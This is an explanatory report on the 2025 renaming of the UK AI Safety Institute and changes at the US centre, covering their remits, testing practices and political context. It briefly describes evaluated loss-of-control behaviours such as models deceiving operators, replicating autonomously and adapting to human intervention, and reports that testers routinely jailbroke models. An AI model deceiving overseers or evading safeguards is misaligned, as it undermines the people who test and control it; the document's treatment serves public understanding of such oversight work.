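# The Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes in 2025

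## The two institutes and the words "safety" and "security" before 2025

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body whose researchers would test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. Because the names changed so often, this report calls the British body the UK institute and the American one the US centre, even for the period when both had "safety" in their names.

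Whether the renaming changed anything depends on what the two institutes did before it and what their founders meant by "safety". UK and US officials used the word broadly, and in 2023 they were already writing "security" next to it.

### Founding, staff and money

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small research team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. "Frontier" AI means the most capable models of the day. Ian Hogarth recalled in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had only one AI researcher when he arrived as chair that June. On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the team permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The government's press release, *Prime Minister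 launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave it a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, counted 23 technical researchers at the UK AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May the institute had more than 30. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so senior security officials were advising the institute when its name included "safety" but not "security".

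The Biden administration announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch and in the same week as the president's executive order on AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. A summary for clients by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy.

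Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the executive order at the White House, became the US institute's first director. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. NIST also assembled a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and civil society groups to support the institute's work.

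The two institutes differed most in funding. Sunak's government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce and promised to repeat the institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that amount. The US institute received $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while NIST's overall budget shrank by more than 10 percent. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), published by the campaign group ARI, blames that cut for serious difficulties in NIST's AI work.

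TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British budget at around ten times the American one. That ratio is probably too high as a yearly comparison, since it sets a starting investment of £100 million against a single year's allocation. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview with Kelly at the Washington think tank CSIS, its own Gregory Allen said he understood British spending to be £50 million a year, or about $65 million, which would make the gap six or seven to one. The US centre also had a legal weakness. Officials had created it by an administrative decision within the agency, without formal authorisation from Congress, so a later administration could reshape it without passing a law. CAIP, another campaign group, complained about the lack of authorisation in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*.

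### Testing without the power to block a release

Both bodies worked mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Safety Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (November 2024) describes several methods. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials, novices or computer science students work on a potentially harmful task with AI help, and researchers measure how much the help improves their performance.

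No result from these tests could keep a product off the market. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave TIME a technical reason for this restraint, saying that evaluators can find some dangers but their science is too weak to rule out all others.

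Kelly described the US centre similarly. Its guidance was voluntary, and she thought that staying out of regulation helped her staff keep up with a fast-moving technology. The Biden order did impose one duty on developers. They had to report to the government any model trained with more than about 10^26 computing operations and the results of their own adversarial tests. But a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had the authority to enforce this, and it had not finished the rules by July 2024.

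Access to unreleased models therefore depended on voluntary agreements, under which a developer lets a government body test its models without being legally required to. The British agreements date back to a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023, where, according to TIME, Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials examine new models before release. He announced "early or priority access" in June, before anyone had settled what that meant in practice.

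British officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then have demanded them too. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. There was still a concern that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them, so the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's sessions and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models and used harmless substitutes. Irving reasoned that a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus can also do so for a dangerous one.

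The arrangement was workable but left the institute dependent on the companies' goodwill. According to Hogarth, nine leading companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before and after release. Yet a House of Commons committee concluded in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Irving acknowledged to TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relations with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

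The US centre signed its first testing agreements on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the two memoranda of understanding, under which the centre would receive major new models before and after their public release and do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. The centre also planned to work with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In October President Biden issued a national security memorandum that added to the centre's duties testing new frontier models and conducting classified evaluations with the National Security Agency.

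The two institutes soon began testing models jointly, starting with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they examined before its release on 22 October 2024 (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). They ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model did better than any they had previously tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and testers could routinely get round its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises a second joint exercise, on a model that OpenAI released on 5 December.

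By its first anniversary, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, some before their release and some after. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in the summer of 2024 planned to establish the institute in law, and the party had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By the start of 2025, the government had still not introduced those rules in Parliament.

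### The British founding paper of November 2023

The founding paper is the fullest official account of the UK institute's purpose. Ministers gave the institute a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. They wrote only briefly about whether its work covered safety, security or both, a question that later attracted much attention: "Both AI safety and security are in scope".

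The government expected early evaluations to fall into four areas. Three months later, Hogarth published a shorter list of areas the institute's testing would focus on.

| Area in the founding paper | What the UK government listed in November 2023 | What Hogarth listed in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help for malicious actors with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and acquiring weapons | "Misuse": chemical and biological capabilities, and cyber offence |
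| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning", damage to democracy and trust in institutions, systemic discrimination | Effects on people who interact with AI, and the tasks for which they use it |
| System safety and security | Weaknesses in safeguards, including insecure model weights, studied partly through attacks on whole systems | "Safeguards": how well safety components withstand attempts to get round them |
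| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, replicating autonomously, adapting to human intervention, helping to build stronger AI | "Autonomous systems": replicating, deceiving people, creating more powerful models |

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write malicious code. "Dual-use" describes the technology that makes this possible, since the same skill that helps a programmer or a drug researcher can also help an attacker. Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. The British evaluators meant to look for abilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving operators, well before it occurred.

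The list narrowed a year before the change of name. The November paper includes bias, discrimination and disinformation, but none of them is named in the February list. This does not prove that the institute had abandoned those subjects. Hogarth kept "societal impacts" as one of his four headings, and in the same report he announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on it. But the institute's first technical results, released in May 2024, covered only cyber, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards and autonomous systems, with nothing on societal impacts. In its anniversary review in November 2024, the institute listed "impacts on society" last among its tests and described its particular focus as "the gravest of risks".

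### The American strategic vision of May 2024

The US institute had no founding document of comparable detail until 21 May 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for it on the opening day of a second AI summit, in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The three goals drawn from these principles were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities that work on it.

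The vision covered risks to individual rights, public safety and national security. Discrimination and loss of privacy fit most naturally under individual rights, while a model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens both public safety and national security. Kelly defined misuse just as broadly two months later, when the centre issued draft guidance for developers with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. She told CSIS that the deliberate misuse it aimed to prevent included synthetic depictions of events that never happened, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons. At this stage American officials were treating harm from AI-generated content as part of the same problem as weapons.

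The vision also acknowledged that AI safety lacked commonly accepted definitions. It listed missing metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods as obstacles too, but the lack of definitions was more basic, because a laboratory cannot measure a property until its staff agree what the property is. Six months earlier, the British government's founding paper had noted "debate and disagreement" over several key terms and offered only working definitions. Neither government had therefore committed itself to a fixed meaning of "safety" that a later minister would have to depart from.

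### Engineering meanings and official meanings

Engineers distinguish the two words fairly consistently. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, chiefly harm from accidents, faults and unforeseen interactions. In his conversation with Kelly, Allen used the example of an electric car with a one-in-ten chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy. Security is the protection of a system and its users against people who intend harm. In the same car, the door locks and immobiliser provide security by stopping a thief from driving off. The distinction affects testing because battery faults are not deliberate, so engineers can estimate how often they will occur, whereas a thief looks for weak points and will try another method when the first fails.

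In their 2023 working definitions, British officials defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental" and might be physical, psychological, social or economic. They defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information about them. Under these definitions, a terrorist getting help from a chatbot is a safety problem, because the chatbot is working, nobody has stolen it, and the harm falls on third parties. Most of the institute's misuse testing in 2024 was therefore "safety" work in its founders' vocabulary, although many engineers would call it security because it involves a hostile person. People have long disputed which usage governments should adopt.

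"Security" was no clearer, since the founding paper uses it in three senses. One of these, used in the formal definition, is cybersecurity, which concerns risks to the AI system itself. An intruder who copies a company's model weights breaches security in this sense even if the model never answers a harmful question.

Protection against malicious users is different because the user may be an ordinary customer with a valid account. Such a user "jailbreaks" a model by wording requests to bypass its safeguards and get answers its developer meant to block. The government put this under "system safety and security". In spring 2024, testers at the institute found that even basic jailbreaks worked on publicly available models.

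Finally, national security is the protection of the state and its population against grave threats such as weapons, sabotage and foreign interference. Ministers argued that only governments could run evaluations for these threats, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. This was one of their main reasons for having a public institute.

A single incident can involve all three senses. A foreign agent might steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack on a power grid. The theft is a cybersecurity failure, removing the safeguards allows malicious use, and the choice of target makes the incident a matter for the intelligence services. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications involves none of the three senses, because it has no attacker and poses no threat to the state. Of the terms in the 2023 paper, only "safety" covers it.

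Loss of control is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. The British government described it as a kind of accident, which makes it a safety problem under the engineers' distinction. But its evaluators planned to look for the abilities to deceive operators and adapt to attempts to intervene, which a security engineer would expect from an intelligent opponent.

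## The United Kingdom, February 2025: from Safety Institute to Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The abbreviation AISI still fitted, and Ian Hogarth remained chair. In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work would stay the same, but his department ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Rishi Sunak had included bias in the institute's remit in 2023.

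Kyle gave four reasons for the new name. Several journalists instead concluded that Britain was aligning itself with Washington, because the US vice president had dismissed worries about AI safety at a summit in Paris three days before Kyle's speech.

### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed its closing declaration, but the UK and the US did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the signatories promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, with wider access to the technology and more attention to its environmental impact.

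In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He listed four commitments, which the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces. The Trump administration would keep American AI the world's standard, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free from "ideological bias" and censorship, and favour growth that benefits workers. The administration uses "ideological bias" to mean political slant built into AI systems.

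The British government gave different reasons for not signing. A Downing Street spokesman, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Vance objected to regulation and to dwelling on risk, while Britain objected partly because the text neglected one kind of risk. Britain did sign other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

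The government never gave a more specific explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that he found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. When a member of the House of Lords raised the matter in July 2025, Twycross (2025), a government minister, replied with almost the same two sentences Downing Street had used in February.

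### Four accounts of the change

Kyle and his officials explained the renaming several times over ten days. The UK government published the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* on 14 February. Kyle made the fullest argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and a shorter one in an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The table compares the four explanations.

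| Subject | Press release | Munich speech | ITN interview | Letter to Onwurah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The work "won't change"; the focus is "renewed" | The name matches what most people would expect | The name describes work already under way | The name "better reflects" the institute's focus |
| Bias and free speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | Its scientists do not look into free speech or decide what counts as bias | Kyle does not raise them | The institute "will not focus" on them; the department deals with them elsewhere |
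| Deliberate harm | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | The same, and planning acts of violence | Chemical, biological and radiological dangers | The same as the press release |
| Loss of control | No explicit mention | A research subject; losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" | No mention | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Growth | Public confidence will speed up adoption | Businesses will only use technology they trust | AI offers opportunities as well as dangers | Britain cannot seize the opportunity without reducing the risks |

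In Munich Kyle supported his case with the institute's findings. AI capabilities relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months. In 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to evade its safeguards. He also described a fraud in which criminals stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live deepfake video call. These findings are good reasons to have such an institute but weaker reasons to rename it, since its staff had produced them under the old name.

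### The reasons Kyle gave

Kyle told Brooks that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In his six or seven months as minister, he had seen the institute test models for help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and work with companies to reduce the dangers before the models were released. This description of the work is mostly fair. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, concerned dangers of this kind.

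Kyle went too far in saying that he was being honest about it "for the first time". The institute had published those results and said in November 2024 that it concentrated on the gravest risks. The new name made an already public emphasis easier to see. Kyle also announced in Munich that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. There may be good reasons to keep weapons-related findings private, but doing so limits how much openness the new name could bring.

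His appeal to public expectations has less support. Kyle said the change matched what "most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", and repeated the point in his letter, but cited no poll or consultation either time. Most people may well want a government AI institute to study weapons and crime, but that does not mean they want it to ignore discrimination. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

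Kyle said in Munich that the institute's staff were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, because they were not politicians and should not be. He had a point. People disagree about what fair treatment requires, and an unelected technical body that settled such disputes on its own authority would be exercising political power. A government laboratory that ruled on the political slant of chatbots would also attract suspicion from every party.

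But a laboratory can measure a difference without deciding whether it is acceptable. Researchers can measure how often a recruitment program rejects women and men with identical qualifications, and leave Parliament, regulators and courts to decide what is unlawful. The institute could have studied bias the way it already studied weapons, where its staff measured how much a model helped without declaring any model safe.

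Kyle's own letter to Onwurah also weakens the argument. In it, he said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". Anyone running such a scheme must form some view of what bias is. Kyle made a reasonable case for dividing the work between teams, but he did not show that the subject is unsuitable for government scientists.

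Finally, Kyle presented security as a condition of economic growth. He argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so the faster the government made the country safe, the faster people could benefit. His ministry had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan a few weeks earlier and wanted companies and public services to use AI widely. The link between trust and adoption is plausible, though he offered no evidence of how strong it is.

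This reasoning applies to bias at least as well as to weapons. A bank choosing a system to assess loan applications has more reason to worry about unlawful discrimination than about whether the system can explain how to make a nerve agent. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told The Independent that security and transparency reinforce each other in building public confidence. If the aim is trust, that is a reason for a broad remit, and Kyle still had to explain why he wanted a narrow one.

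### "Won't change" and "will not focus"

The promise of continuity and the exclusion of bias, which appear a few paragraphs apart in the press release, are compatible if the institute had never done much on bias. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the institute to promote the use of AI, took roughly this view. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the centre's Ayesha Bhatti called the renaming a missed opportunity that achieved little. In her account, the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, and the main news was that it would "no longer commit to considering" issues like bias and disinformation.

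Her verb is well chosen, because a commitment can disappear even when nobody has done much to fulfil it, though this one had led to some activity. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, recalled that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport or emergency services. He asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer when he published. The answer came ten days later, in the letter to Onwurah.

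The wording of the institute's website also changed, and Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's comparison of the old and new versions. One reason for evaluating models changed from "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". References to "unequal outcomes" and to AI "harming individual welfare" disappeared, and keeping the public "safe and secure" replaced "public accountability". These edits all shift the emphasis from harm to particular people towards the stability of society as a whole, though they do not prove that any experiment stopped.

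The government's wording on bias was also inconsistent. The press release said the institute "will not focus" on it in future, while Kyle's speech used the present tense to describe what the scientists were not doing. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, was milder still. It said the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which allows for some work on these subjects. The statement also presented the institute's priorities as those it had "always focussed on", which leaves out the 2023 remit.

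The mention of freedom of speech is also odd because Kyle was denying an activity that the institute's founders had not assigned to it, at least not in those terms. The closest subjects in the founding paper's list of tests were disinformation and manipulation, and studying how persuasive a model's false claims can be is very different from restricting what people may say. The denial makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected "AI safety" of being a cover for censorship.

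"The work won't change" was thus a fair description of the institute's main testing programme, but not of its remit. It also left out the new team and partnerships that Kyle announced in the same press release.

### Loss of control

Some early readers thought that Kyle had removed a second subject. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the possibility of "AI running amok". Fortune first published his article just after midnight British time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke, so he had to rely on what the government had released in advance. His conclusion was understandable, because the examples in the press release all involve people who intend harm, and only the general phrase "the most serious risks" could cover anything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would dedicate itself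 to countering cyber threats, which is narrower than even the press release.

Kyle said in the speech that the institute's scientists were researching how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons, how it could help with cyberattacks, and "how AI could undermine human control". Later he turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

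Ten days later, Kyle repeated part of this to Parliament in a more cautious form. His letter to Onwurah and his written statement both repeat the passage on Bengio's report almost word for word, and the statement adds that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Both leave out the sentence about AGI and the line about human control. The passage comes at the end of each document, after opening paragraphs about weapons and crime.

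Hogarth had tried to prevent the misunderstanding in a comment that Transformer published on the day of the announcement. He said that threats to security did not come only from bad actors, and that the institute continued to take seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems". His remark in the press release made neither point. The institute's later publications support what he told Transformer. In March 2025, AISI described its technical work on misuse alongside its work on loss of control.

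The confusion comes from the word "security", because loss of control can happen without an attacker. To fit it under the new name, Kyle had to widen "security" to include threats from machines that nobody is directing. He did this in the speech, but hardly at all in the document most journalists read first.

### Criminal misuse and the defence partnership

The most concrete change to the institute's work was the new criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security issues jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle's main example was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds it online and has it removed, had quadrupled in a year. Ministers were already planning to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce it.

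AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how the team went about this. Its researchers worry about AI's ability to generate realistic audio, video and images, to plan elaborate schemes with the help of web searches, and to act through agents that could keep a criminal operation running without supervision. They first identify the stages of a crime where AI would help most. Then they build tests of how much a model helps, analyse anonymised records of real use for signs of misuse, and ask specialists to play the part of criminals. They also planned to test consumer apps built on the models, such as image editors.

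The team took time to form. The institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work when it published this account, during a recruitment drive that UKTN (2025) reported in July, five months after Kyle announced the team. The institute had also not yet decided which interventions to recommend. In its May 2025 research agenda, it described its work on child sexual abuse material as an emerging area that it was exploring.

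The team also shows that the government kept part of the old "societal" agenda, choosing that part by whether a criminal was involved. A deepfake of a bank official and an indecent image of a child are both content harms, since the damage lies in what the system produces, but they stayed within the remit because they involve crimes. Unfair treatment by a hiring system fell outside it because nobody is using the system to commit a crime, although discrimination in recruitment is also against the law in Britain.

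The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess scientific abilities of AI that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The press release also mentions the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Hogarth described this as "deepening" an existing partnership with the national security community, which is supported by the fact that GCHQ's director had earlier sat on the advisory board. The ties later grew closer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, had replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute.

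Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thought the defence partnership deserved more attention than it got. Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. This was a prediction, since the announcement covers only the assessment of risks. Her technical concern does not depend on it. Frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. An institute that examined such systems superficially "under the banner of security" could make them look ready for military use when they were not. She wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

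### The agreement with Anthropic

On the same day, Kyle announced a partnership with the American AI company Anthropic. He and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. Anthropic and Kyle's department would explore how the company's model Claude could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to cooperate on scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would share its Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to study how people use AI at work.

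The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves later purchasing decisions open. But it led to the department choosing Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. Kyle had also promised to seek similar deals with other companies, and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July.

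Under the clause on the institute, the department and Anthropic would continue their joint research on the capabilities and "security risks" of AI systems, and reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". Kyle's department was promoting a company's product in public services while its own institute tested that company's models. Khlaaf warned against this arrangement. The memorandum gives Anthropic no influence over test results, and the institute had depended on the goodwill of companies since 2023. But a department that hopes to build services on Claude has a new reason to prefer favourable findings, and the memorandum contains no safeguard against that.

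### Was Britain following Washington?

Reporters immediately linked the renaming to the Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented it as a way for Britain to align better with the US. Meyer described a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, approved of the change but saw it primarily as an attempt to win the president's favour.

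The timing supports them. Kyle spoke three days after Vance, in the week both countries refused to sign the Paris declaration, and at a conference that Vance was also due to attend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave evidence to MPs in London. The transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025) shows that he used the name "AI Safety Institute" throughout and gave no hint that it would change three days later. Asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI had affected the partnership with the American institute, he said the British one was "going ahead exactly as it always has". This could mean that Kyle decided late or that Vallance was withholding the news.

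The choice of words is stronger evidence than the dates. Vance had promised AI free from ideological bias and censorship, and the British government then declared that its institute would not concern itself with bias or freedom of speech. In the founding paper, "bias" had meant unfair treatment of groups of people rather than political slant, but a promise not to address "bias" would please an American official whichever meaning he had in mind. The day before the government published its press release, Kyle told Axios (2025) that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". That line also resembled Vance's message, but it does not appear in the release.

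Downing Street's denial of American influence was about the Paris declaration. The prime minister's spokesman told reporters "This isn't about the US" on 11 February, before the government had announced the institute's new name. Even on the declaration, the denial was not entirely convincing. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that Kyle had called the US an "unignorable force" on 10 February, and American objections to the text were already public when the spokesman claimed to be unaware of the US position.

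Kyle's statements are hard to reconcile with the theory that the UK was aligning itself with American policy. Vance had just posted online that the risks of AI were either overstated or difficult to avoid. Kyle told his audience in Munich that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic, and he ordered his institute to test more models. Days earlier he had told The Times, in remarks that Transformer quotes, that Labour still intended to make testing before release compulsory for the leading companies, and that he was confident Trump would not object. That intention counts for less, however, because the law did not follow quickly. In July Twycross was still writing of the government's "ambition" to legislate.

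The institute's work also began to narrow too early for Trump to have caused it. Hogarth had left bias and disinformation off his list of testing areas in February 2024, when Sunak and Biden were both in office. Transformer's writer also defended the separation on political grounds, arguing that campaigners who pressed in 2023 for a definition of "AI safety" broad enough to include ethics and bias had made it harder to act on catastrophic risks, because Republicans who disliked one part of a package would reject all of it. On this view, "security" was a less divisive name for the same research. Some American lawmakers had also proposed a new name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had sponsored a bipartisan bill to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". According to Axios, the bill passed its committee in 2024.

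No public document shows that the Americans asked for the change or that Kyle made it to please them, so the case that he was aligning with the new US administration rests on timing and vocabulary. That motive would explain the choice of that particular week and the sentence about bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle's own reasons explain badly, but it doesn't explain the institute's research well, since most of it was in place before Trump's election. Most likely, Kyle gave an existing programme a name that the new administration could accept, and gave up a part of the remit that the institute had done little to fulfil. If he hoped to protect cooperation with the American institute, he had some success. In a later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments agreed to advance the partnership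 between their institutes, exchange staff and promote "secure AI innovation".

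## The rewritten agreement for the US institute's research partners

In March 2025, three months before American officials renamed the US institute, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It had also asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Genevieve Smith (2025) quoted this passage from Wired in an essay criticising the change.

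### The consortium and what its members sign

The partners belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose task was to help NIST work out how to measure AI systems. NIST received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST's member list (2024) included Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation.

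Every member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard American contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation pool expertise, data and facilities for a joint project. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so members joined to influence NIST's methods and guidelines and to work on them with others.

Some partners had joined for subjects that NIST later removed from the agreement. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, the network equipment maker Cisco named fairness among its commitments, and Benefits Data Trust, a charity that helped people claim public benefits, wrote of expanding "equity and opportunity". Adobe looked forward to developing tools for authenticating digital content, a field where it already led an industry initiative. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, which tests models for dangerous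 abilities, instead welcomed the chance to advance evaluation as a science, and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton offered expertise in national security.

### Old and new wording

NIST set out the original terms in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) lists 17 kinds of expertise that members might contribute and nine tasks for the consortium. NIST still publishes a similar invitation on its website, last updated on 20 October 2026, which now lists 11 kinds of expertise. The table compares both invitations with the changes that Wired reported. The invitations describe what NIST wanted from the people who would sign the contract, but neither is the contract itself.

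| Subject | Invitation, November 2023 | Agreement, March 2025 (as reported) | Invitation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, responsibility, fairness | "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness" all listed as expertise | All three removed | All three absent |
| Trust and the human side of AI | "Trustworthy AI", "Human-AI Teaming and Interaction" and "Socio-technical methodologies" listed | No change reported | All three absent |
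| Attacks on AI systems | "AI Red Teaming" listed | No change reported | Red-teaming absent, "security vulnerabilities" added |
| Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for "authenticating digital content" | Labelling content and tracing its origin removed | No list of tasks |
| Bias | Covered by "AI Fairness" | Priority for reducing "ideological bias" | No mention of bias of any kind |

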